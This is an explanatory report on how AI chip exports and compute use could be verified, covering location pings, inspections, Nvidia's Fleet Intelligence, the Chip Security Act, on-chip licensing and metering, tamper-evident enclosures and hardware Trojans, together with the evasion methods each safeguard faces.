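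The equipment is cheap by industry standards. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, plus perhaps less than $1 million for a firmware update. The upper estimate for the servers is under 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for 2027 for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. A demonstration with H100s ran on Google's cloud servers, which suggests that some landmarks already exist, though the verifier would have to trust Google about where they are.

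These estimates come from the institute that proposed the method. A study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The three researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods that infer a position from the surrounding network did not.

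Feldgoise and his colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. With so many scenarios, the ranking is unlikely to depend on one lucky choice of numbers. Simulations cannot replace field experience, however, which is scarce, and Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations. He recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results, and thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

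### Inspections and declarations

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compared methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. The ratings are their own judgements:

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | high | costly in staff; the owner can stage it |
| Remote video inspection | medium | staged scenes or AI-generated video |
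| Check of export documents | low | forged papers and hidden ownership |
| Delay-based location | high | little visibility during shipping and storage |

An inspector who visits a site sees only what the owner has put there. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme replaced servers that had already left with non-working replicas that had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant impersonated an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. A ping would have exposed the replicas because they had no key to sign with. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and check the identity of the people who show them around.

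Inspectors also need a list of the chips that should be at a site. BIS's export records show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not its current stock. Only a special class of approved data centers has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

A sworn declaration is the cheapest form of evidence and the easiest to falsify. The penalty for lying may deter an established cloud company, but it does little to deter a shell company that imports chips into Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald described this pattern to Transformer. The exporter may also sign in good faith and be wrong. Under current US law, Nvidia is not responsible for what resellers do with its chips unless it knows they intend to divert them.

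Pings also work poorly against the same shell company, because chips in a crate do not answer. The verifier can set a date by which each exported chip must report from its declared site, and treat silence after that date as a reason to investigate. Some chips will be silent because they are broken, in storage or waiting for a building to be finished. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest pinging continuously and sending inspectors where the results look odd.

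They also rate highly an untried method in which the owner must send back specific, randomly chosen chips at short notice. CSET rejected mail-in inspections, which seem much the same, as not secure enough. The deadline probably matters most, because a smuggler who has two weeks can fly the requested chip back from China.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software with some of these functions, in December 2025. Customers install the software, which uses data from their GPUs to monitor the chips' health, integrity and inventory, according to TRT World. The software estimates location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, and it relies on the chips' confidential-computing functions. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking into older generations. Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed the software could show which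 country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

When it was optional, the tool could do little against smuggling, because a smuggler would not install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it will verify which chips these providers have and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

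Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. The new requirement should raise coverage, but it applies to companies that buy openly from Nvidia and want to keep doing so. Diverted chips are more likely to come from shell companies and resellers.

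Nvidia also runs the servers and decides who must take part. US officials may accept this, but a rival government would want its own landmarks, or at least access to the raw timings.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make location checks a legal requirement rather than a company policy. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026.

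The version of the Chip Security Act quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism would have to reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible at the time. The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users.

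The definition of a mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and Commerce would choose among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company declarations and pings. The law's strength would depend on what Commerce later chose, since a rule that accepts declarations would catch far fewer smugglers than one that requires pings.

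Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text describes the audits as "periodic", which could give owners time to move incriminating equipment. Commerce could still order surprise visits, but the word "periodic" does not require them. A June 2026 amendment by Huizenga (House Rules Committee, 2026) proposed that the government assess possible mechanisms and their costs, and develop incentives for companies to adopt them.

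At the start of December 2026, the act was still a bill. Its supporters want to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, and Rehman expected the final text of that bill that month. Mondaq described a companion version as already in the Senate's defense bill, but in November Newsroom America listed the act among three chip-security bills still being considered for inclusion.

The chip industry opposes the requirement. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing,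 and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

Foster is a sponsor of the bill and is recalling a private conversation, so his word alone would be weak evidence. His account is more credible because Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, a product that locates chips by measuring delay. The association has a stronger case for "untested", because no operator in the published trials was trying to deceive anyone, as a smuggler would.

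Nvidia also disputes the need for location checks. Infobae reports that in October 2026 the company said the diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists was insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has. The estimate of 450,000 chips does not directly contradict this, because it is meant to include undetected smuggling, which also makes it uncertain.

### The quarrel over backdoors

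Chinese officials see tracking as a threat to the buyer. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. According to the statement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely.

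Nvidia has denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the denial and agrees with it. The center, which campaigns for the bill, points to a clause that the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The law would give nobody the means to turn off a chip, even if a ping showed that it was in China. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

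Nvidia's denial is technically compatible with the case for pings. A chip can reveal its identity and rough distance by signing a random number, without giving anyone access to its data or accepting a command to stop. A Chinese buyer may still worry about the signing software, because Nvidia has not published its complete security design and can issue updates. Published code and landmark servers run by both governments would help.

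Nvidia fears that foreign customers will not care about the distinction. If they see American chips as surveillance devices, some may turn to Huawei, although Transformer judged in 2025 that Chinese competitors were far behind in quality and scale. People who buy smuggled Nvidia chips want them because the alternatives are worse, so they would probably keep the chips offline rather than switch.

### The work can move without the chip

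Even a perfect ping cannot show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU whose reported location, Singapore, is both correct and lawful. An American company might be using it to serve customers in the region, or a middleman linked to China might be using it, with many others, to train a model.

A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia sends its programs and data over the internet and receives the trained model the same way. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over such rentals. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate had neither held nor scheduled a vote by November, according to ChinaTalk's *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*. As designed, the bill would cover only clusters that serve a single customer and are large enough for frontier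 training, leaving out smaller rentals and inference. Opponents argue that renting has an advantage over selling because the owner can cut the customer off.

Enforcing such a rule requires knowing how much computing capacity each customer rents. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors examine the capacity cloud providers allocate to each customer, and they rate this as moderately effective. The audit relies on the provider's own records, so a provider can hide a customer by entering another name. Ping-based location checks would not detect this, because the GPUs would still respond on time.

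## Metering and licensing inside the chip

A verifier who relies on a cloud provider's records has to trust the provider. If chips counted their own operations and signed the totals, the verifier would have a second source. A chip could also enforce a limit by stopping when it had used up its allowance. The main proposals are to reuse counters that chips already contain, to spread thousands of small locks over the chip, or to seal in a second processor that keeps the count.

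Regulators already have a use for such a figure. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers' own figures, and that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

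### From one chip's count to a training run

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run achieves 40% of that:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Suppose 10,000 chips train a model for a month and together reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Each chip has performed only about 10²¹ operations, and a chip that spent the month answering customers' questions could have the same count. The verifier therefore has to know which chips worked on the model and add up their counts.

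*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who uses a whole data center for one training run but claims that 80% of it is doing inference. In the case above, the developer would declare 2 × 10²⁴ operations of training, well below the threshold, and the chips' counts would not contradict the claim. A developer could also present one long run as several unrelated runs.

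To prevent this, a chip that sends partial results must also send the number of operations used to produce them. But simply adding these numbers counts some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and returns the new result with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations when there were only 3,000. The error grows quickly because chips in a training run exchange results constantly. If two chips with equal counts kept adding each other's totals, each would record 512 times the true total after ten exchanges.

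### Counters that chips already have

The H100's performance counters tally events inside the chip to help engineers find faults in their programs. Ansari, citing a RAND analysis, reports that the counters record floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw and traffic on the chip's links. Nvidia could turn them into a meter by adding the totals to the attestation report that the chip signs with its secret key. Enforcing a limit would require additional logic to stop the chip when the total reaches a licensed maximum.

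This design is the cheapest because it uses counters that already exist, but Ansari judges it the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. The counters are accessible through the chip's firmware and were not designed to resist tampering. If an owner alters one, the chip will put a valid signature on a false number. Confidential-computing mode also disables the counters at present, and Nvidia would have to change that before an operator could both protect a customer's work and report how much work was done. Ansari would use the counters in the near term for domestic rules, where cloud providers are cooperative.

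### An offline licence from issue to renewal

A meter can also control whether the chip runs. In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND separately proposed it the same year. The licence is a small digital file that the chip reads. O'Gara and colleagues stress that it is unrelated to the export licence a government grants for a sale.

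*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. It meters clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's work, because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to hours of use. They are a rougher guide to the number of operations, since a chip waiting for data uses cycles without calculating anything.

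The owner applies for a licence by sending the regulator the ID numbers of its chips, by email if necessary. The regulator may also ask who will use the chips, where and for what. If it approves, it creates a file for each chip, listing the chip's ID, a licence number and the number of cycles allowed, and signs the file with its private key. The owner can receive the file over the internet or carry it into a disconnected data center on a storage device.

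When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then searches the chip's memory for a licence and checks four things:

- The licence names this chip.
- Its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
- The allowance is plausible, for instance not negative.
- The signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

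If the licence passes, the firmware records its number, so that the owner cannot use it again, and adds the allowance to the meter.

The meter counts down with every cycle. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such a chip. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error and stays halted. The owner loses whatever remains of a licence when the chip powers off.

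The owner has to apply again to renew a licence, and the regulator can refuse if an inspection has found chips missing. But these licences run out through use and have no end date, so an owner could save some up and keep using the chips after the regulator had stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old ones.

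The chip must store the numbers of used licences where its owner cannot change them. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses needs licences of at least 18 days each to last five years. Longer licences would save fuses, but the regulator would have to wait longer for a chip to stop.

The scheme depends on the firmware. An attacker can disturb the supply voltage during secure boot so that the chip accepts altered firmware that omits the licence check. If the manufacturer signs a flawed version, an owner can keep exploiting the flaw by declining later updates. Someone who steals the regulator's private key can issue licences at will. Petrie expects physical attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The cheap interposers of 2025 attacked a different component, but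 they are a reason not to rely heavily on that expectation.

### Thousands of small locks

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes moving the licence check from the firmware into the circuitry and repeating it thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, called a "security block", controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of the data's address.

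Each block has its own usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random 128-bit number. The owner sends this number to the authorizer, the body that approves use, which signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is valid, increases the allowance. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. The chip is off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

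An attacker would have to bypass thousands of blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weak point. In Petrie's main design, the blocks also hold no secret key, so an attacker can't extract one by opening the chip in a laboratory.

The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. For an H100 with 10,000 blocks:

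10,000 × 40,000 = 0.4 billion transistors

0.4 billion ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip

This estimate assumes that a given share of the transistors takes up the same share of the chip's area. It also leaves out the work of fitting 10,000 blocks into a crowded layout, which Petrie acknowledges could complicate the physical design.

The blocks count only the operations they control. Their allowances limit how long a chip can run, but do not show what it computes or which other chips it works with. In the basic design, the chip does not sign a report of its work; the only signature is the authorizer's, on the licence. A verifier who knows how many licences a chip received can still work out the most work it could have done. Petrie suggests that later versions could sign a log of their work or accept licences only for particular models.

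Renewal would also involve a lot of traffic. With 16 bytes per random number, 10,000 blocks produce 160 kilobytes per chip, or 1.6 gigabytes for a cluster of 10,000 chips. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes per chip implies fewer than a thousand blocks.) The operator of an isolated data center would have to let these numbers out without being able to tell whether they concealed stolen data. If a million chips with 1,000 blocks each renewed twice a day, as Petrie assumes in one calculation, the authorizer would have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second. A signing key in constant use is harder to protect than one that stays in a vault.

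Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. Having many blocks also does not protect against a flaw they all share. If someone breaks the signature method, every block that uses it will accept forged licences, and if the designers leave a route through the chip that no block controls, an attacker can run work along it. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, and auditing the layout for uncontrolled routes.

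### A second processor that keeps the count

A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, assigns the counting to a separate guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea, which came from co-author David Dalrymple. The paper was written for ARIA, a British government research agency. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, in the same sealed enclosure as the chip. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, check them against a rule and sign a certificate with its own key. A certificate might state that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

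The guarantee processor needs a source for each chip's count. Petrie and Aarne list performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip and its power draw as possible sources. A false counter could also give the guarantee processor a wrong count, but the processor can compare several sources and recompute a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to check the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the total.

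To avoid double counting, each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed to its data, and attaches the whole log to whatever it sends. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher number for any chip listed in both. In the earlier example, the log returns to the original chip with 2,000 operations for that chip and 1,000 for the other. The original chip has already recorded its own 2,000, so the total is 3,000. At about 28 bytes per entry, a log takes 280 kilobytes for 10,000 chips and about 28 megabytes for a million, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange.

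A developer could try to evade a limit on training operations by stopping a run just below it, saving the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as ordinary data. The guarantee processor would therefore record a hash of everything that enters from outside, and the data could be used only after an auditor confirmed where it came from or a waiting period passed. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need about ten stages and take more than two years.

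The guarantee processor can enforce a limit by blocking the chip. Its firmware could also require a new licence every few months and refuse to run if the licence requires newer rules than those installed. Opening the enclosure should wipe the secret keys and, if the designers choose, destroy the chip.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to start by putting the guarantee processor on the network card, which outsiders could modify or replace without redesigning the accelerator. There it could read traffic between servers directly, but it would have to read the chip's memory through other components that an attacker might tamper with. The closer the processor is to the chip, the more data it has to handle. They estimate that encrypting the H100's traffic to the wider network would take the equivalent of 0.5% of its computing power, compared with 3% for the NVLink connections and 11% for all traffic to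 and from memory. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Ansari considers it an open question how much performance would suffer if all of a chip's traffic went through a second processor.

Ansari also notes that one processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but is a single point of failure. The counting method makes this worse, because an attacker who extracted the key from one guarantee processor could send out a half-trained model with an empty log, and uncompromised processors would accept the log and start counting from zero. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a single compromised device may also be enough to steal a finished model.

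### What exists in 2026

Only the performance counters are in mass production, and they are not secure meters. In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a category for technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes, and cited a review by Peter Barnett and colleagues that found no functional prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention one FlexHEG hardware prototype, which measures an accelerator's power draw in fine detail from the outside. It tests one of the inputs that a guarantee processor would use, but doesn't test a sealed processor that reads the chip's traffic.

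Petrie's security blocks are a design, and he calculated their size from published circuits. In 2024 he estimated, without access to the chips' internal details, that a firmware proof of concept for offline licensing would take three months and a more robust version would take six months.

Software is further along. Petrie and Aarne report that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software that uses the attestation keys in existing CPUs and GPUs to produce signed records of how a model was trained. These records are only as secure as the keys, and TEE.fail describes how researchers extracted Intel's.

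### Foster's proposal

In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the Chip Security Act, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop them from booting without a proper licence under export controls. The act took up only the tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft deferred stronger measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

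The bill he plans for 2027 returns to the idea of licences, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. Newsroom America doesn't specify who would sign the licences, how long they would last or whether chips already sold would need them. If the check happens only when a chip connects to an outside network, a smuggler could run chips in an isolated cluster, whereas Petrie's meter would stop them there too.

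### Who can switch the chips off

If a chip needs regular permission to run, whoever controls the keys that sign its licences can decide whether it runs. Petrie lists ways an attacker could exploit this. An attacker who copies the keys can unlock every chip that accepts them, and one who destroys all copies disables those chips permanently. Cutting communications can also stop the chips once their current licences run out. Even without an attacker, a design flaw in the chip's licensing blocks could stop legitimate work.

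The rightful holder of the keys also poses a risk. A government that licensed chips abroad could refuse to renew the licenses during a trade dispute, which the mechanism is designed to allow. Under mandatory licensing, Nvidia could no longer tell Chinese buyers that its chips have no kill switch.

Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". As one safeguard, they propose an open design like those of OpenTitan and Caliptra. Aarne and Petrie doubt that publishing the design would be enough to satisfy a suspicious state, since people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the system together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the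 device would lock if the two disagreed. But then either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its processor disagree, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that duplicate processors may increase the risk of sabotage. Open design also protects only against hidden features, so it would not prevent abuse of the openly declared power to refuse a licence.

Another safeguard is to require several parties to approve each change to the rules, which prevents one government from imposing new restrictions alone. Petrie proposes the same for licences, mainly as protection against theft. But chips that need regular renewals also stop when too many parties refuse to sign. If k of n parties must sign, a thief needs k keys, while n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chips. With five parties:

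| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Any gain in protection against theft also makes a shutdown easier. Petrie and Aarne suggest guaranteeing a minimum level of performance that no later rule could take away. A generous minimum would let a violator do a lot, while a very low one would hardly protect anyone. And nobody could repair a security flaw in the guaranteed version without the owners' cooperation.

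The strongest safeguard is to have the guarantee processor report without enforcing anything. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new coercive power. They add that determined states can already conduct comprehensive surveillance, but automatic reports from every chip would make it much cheaper. Still, nobody could stop a chip by withholding a signature, provided the hardware is incapable of blocking the chip. If all traffic passes through the guarantee processor, a firmware update could turn a reporting device into an enforcing one. A processor that only reads a copy of the traffic avoids this, but an attacker can more easily feed it false data.

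Reporting without enforcement answers the objection well enough for a treaty between rival states, because a state that learns of a violation can respond by other means. It does little against smuggling, since a smuggler can ignore a bad report. Foster's plan needs chips that stop working, and sharing the keys would give other governments a say in American export controls. Congress is unlikely to accept that, so the objection still applies to his plan. Reporting has a weakness too, because other states will respond to a violation only if they believe the count, and to believe it they need to know whether anyone has opened the enclosure.

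## Tamper-evident enclosures and checking the silicon

A chip's signed report is credible only if nobody has opened the device to alter it and the factory built the chip as its designers intended. A well-made enclosure can reveal a break-in. Checking the factory's work is harder because someone has to compare billions of microscopic transistors with design files that the manufacturer keeps secret.

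### How an enclosure detects a breach

Banks keep their most sensitive keys in hardware security modules, small computers that erase the keys if someone breaks in. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes how the enclosures of these devices have developed. In the first generation it describes, a mesh of fine conductive tracks surrounds the electronics, and a sensor continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance changes and the device erases its keys.

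The sensor needs a battery, since otherwise an attacker could unplug the device and open it undetected. To make the battery last, designers have to accept coarse measurements. An attacker may also get around the mesh by cutting the wire that carries the alarm.

Newer enclosures derive a key from the mesh's capacitance, the amount of charge that neighbouring tracks hold at a given voltage. Small irregularities in manufacturing make the pattern of values different in every enclosure, so engineers call such an enclosure a physical unclonable function, or PUF. Each time the power comes on, a circuit measures the pattern, computes a key from it and uses the key to decrypt the device's other secrets. A hole in the wall changes the capacitance, so the circuit computes the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this protects a device while it is switched off,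 and that the circuit can keep checking the wall once the device is running.

The H100's identity key is stored in fuses, where a mesh cannot encrypt it. An enclosure added to existing servers would therefore need its own key, and the verifier would ask for two signatures, one from the chip and one from the enclosure.

Environmental changes, such as temperature shifts, also alter the capacitance, and the circuit has to correct for them. Suppose the mesh yields 400 bits, a hot day flips 12 of them, and a fine drill hole flips 8. An error-correcting code that repairs 12 wrong bits will also repair the 8 flipped by drilling on a cool day, so the device will start normally. If the code repairs only 7, the device will detect the drilling but will also lock on a hot day.

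False alarms that lock a device would be a constant problem in a large data center, rather than the occasional nuisance they are in a bank. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, with eight per server, has 1,250 servers. If each enclosure raised one false alarm in ten years, the operator would lose a server about every three days, and inspectors might stop taking alarms seriously. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype that distinguishes two normal conditions from four kinds of physical attack, responds in stages, and can recover from a mistaken alarm. The prototype was designed for battlefield electronics, so it did not have to handle the heat and cabling of a GPU server.

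The enclosure must contain the CPU and its memory as well as the accelerator, which in practice means enclosing most of the server. In the attacks of 2025, attackers placed the interposer between the CPU and its memory, so an enclosure around the accelerator alone would not have stopped them.

Some attacks don't breach the enclosure, such as working out a key from the server's power draw. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for protecting AI models from theft, calls for radio shielding and power conditioning in the building and shielded enclosures for the racks. It also calls for accelerators that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. AI companies may therefore want much of this equipment for their own security. But the standard is meant to protect an operator from thieves, and a treaty's inspectors would also have to confirm that the operator had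 not weakened the shielding.

### Seals, cameras and radio waves

A mesh that erases keys when someone breaks in is tamper-responsive. A seal is only tamper-evident, but it needs no power and costs very little.

The simplest seal is a sticker over a screw. *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, which discusses seals for a small secure computer, warns that an attacker can easily replace even a holographic sticker with a duplicate. A better seal has a random pattern that is hard to copy, such as the fibres in a piece of paper or the glitter in nail polish painted over a seam. An inspector photographs the pattern at installation and compares the seal with the photograph at the next visit. If each check takes five minutes, one inspector would need about 104 hours to check 1,250 servers.

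An extra protective layer can also hide evidence of tampering. In the nShield Edge, a small commercial security module, epoxy resin covers the electronics and a seal protects the case. Marks in the resin would reveal an attack, but Entrust's *Physical Security* notes that the seal prevents anyone from inspecting the resin.

Cameras can monitor a data center between inspections. O'Gara and colleagues observe that many data centers already have video surveillance that could supplement inspections, though there is a limit to how thorough inspections can be. Even the tamper-evident cameras that Aarne proposes may not show what a technician does inside an open server.

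Another method fills the computer's case with radio waves. An object that enters the case changes how the waves reflect, and a receiver detects the change. Staat and colleagues proposed this "anti-tamper radio" in 2022, assuming that an attacker could not predict how tampering would affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) disputes this assumption because a determined attacker might build a replica of the case and practise on it. A data center operator has plenty of identical servers to practise on. The paper also identifies signal coverage as a problem, since the waves must reach everywhere an attacker might put a tool.

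### Heat, cables and repairs

A payment terminal uses little power and needs few connections, so designers can surround it with an almost unbroken wall. A server with eight H100s produces several kilowatts of heat. The resin that protects a small module would trap that heat, so the server's enclosure needs air vents or coolant pipes. It also needs openings for power and for the fast cables that link the accelerators. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) names cooling and high-bandwidth connections as obstacles because both have to cross the wall. An attacker can try to pass a probe through any opening, so designers would have to put bends, filters or extra sensors there.

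Servers also need repairs, and a technician who opens one to replace a part damages the mesh just as an attacker would. Someone must then fit a new wall and record its fingerprint, and a dishonest operator could insert an interposer at that point. If inspectors attend every repair, expensive machines stand idle until they arrive.

Guards can ease this problem. A forum post, *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, describes keeping GPUs in something like a military base. Staff could then open the enclosures for maintenance, and an enclosure that only slowed an attacker would still be useful if the guards noticed the breach. The post assumes the guards are on the defender's side. Under a treaty, the operator's own guards might let the attacker in, so both parties would have to supply guards or watch the site together.

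Enclosures for whole servers already exist. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the highest level in a US standard for cryptographic modules. The claim comes from a promotional page and does not show that the design could cool eight accelerators or carry their traffic.

Jonathan Happel's company TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, and sought engineers to design its sensor layers and conductive tracks. TamperSec does not appear to have published test results, so outsiders cannot judge how small a hole its sensors can detect or how often they raise false alarms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) still listed a tamper-evident enclosure as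 the first project for future work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found only limited evidence in 2024 that tamper-proofing works in practice, and nothing published since supplies the missing evidence for accelerators.

### Where a hardware Trojan can enter

If a chip leaves the factory with a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to its circuitry, an intact enclosure protects the Trojan too. For example, a few extra gates in a guarantee processor could stop the count whenever a secret number appeared in the data. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* calls such supply-chain problems the biggest obstacle to a new generation of secure hardware, because a remote verifier needs to know that a signature comes from a key in the expected hardware.

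HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, describes how a design reaches the factory. Its owner may give a description of the chip's logic to an outside design house, which converts it into a layout, a file of all the shapes on the chip. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils for printing those shapes onto silicon. Someone then cuts out each die (a single piece of silicon) and packages it. A Trojan can enter at each stage:

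| Stage | Possible attack | Would images of the chip reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | a malicious block from another company | no, because the design files contain it too |
| Mask | added or altered shapes | yes, if the images are sharp enough |
| Fabrication | different dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves | hard to see, because the shapes stay the same |
| Packaging | a substitute die | yes, but only in the chips that inspectors open |

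NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the main risk of Trojans in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Chip companies routinely license parts of a design from others, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* reports little transparency about the security of these parts. No software update can remove a Trojan in the circuitry.

Making the chips at home does not remove the danger. Hicks, a researcher interviewed by Semiconductor Engineering, expects foreign governments to place spies in American factories or pressure the people who work there. In a treaty between rivals, a factory in either country would also be foreign to the other.

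### Electrical tests and microscope images

Factories already test finished chips extensively, but the tests mainly check that a chip does what it should. They are poor at finding extra behavior that occurs only rarely. If a Trojan activates only when it receives one particular 128-bit number, a tester that tried a billion numbers a second for a year would have about a 1 in 10²² chance of finding that number.

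Inspectors can use other electrical tests to look for the Trojan's side effects. Extra circuits draw a little power, give off a little heat and may delay a signal. Inspectors can compare these quantities with those of a chip they trust, and they can test every chip because the test leaves it intact. But no two chips are exactly alike, and a small Trojan's effects can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. A Trojan of 1,000 gates, at four transistors a gate, would add 0.000005% to the H100's 80 billion transistors. Inspectors also have no trustworthy chip for comparison if every chip contains the Trojan.

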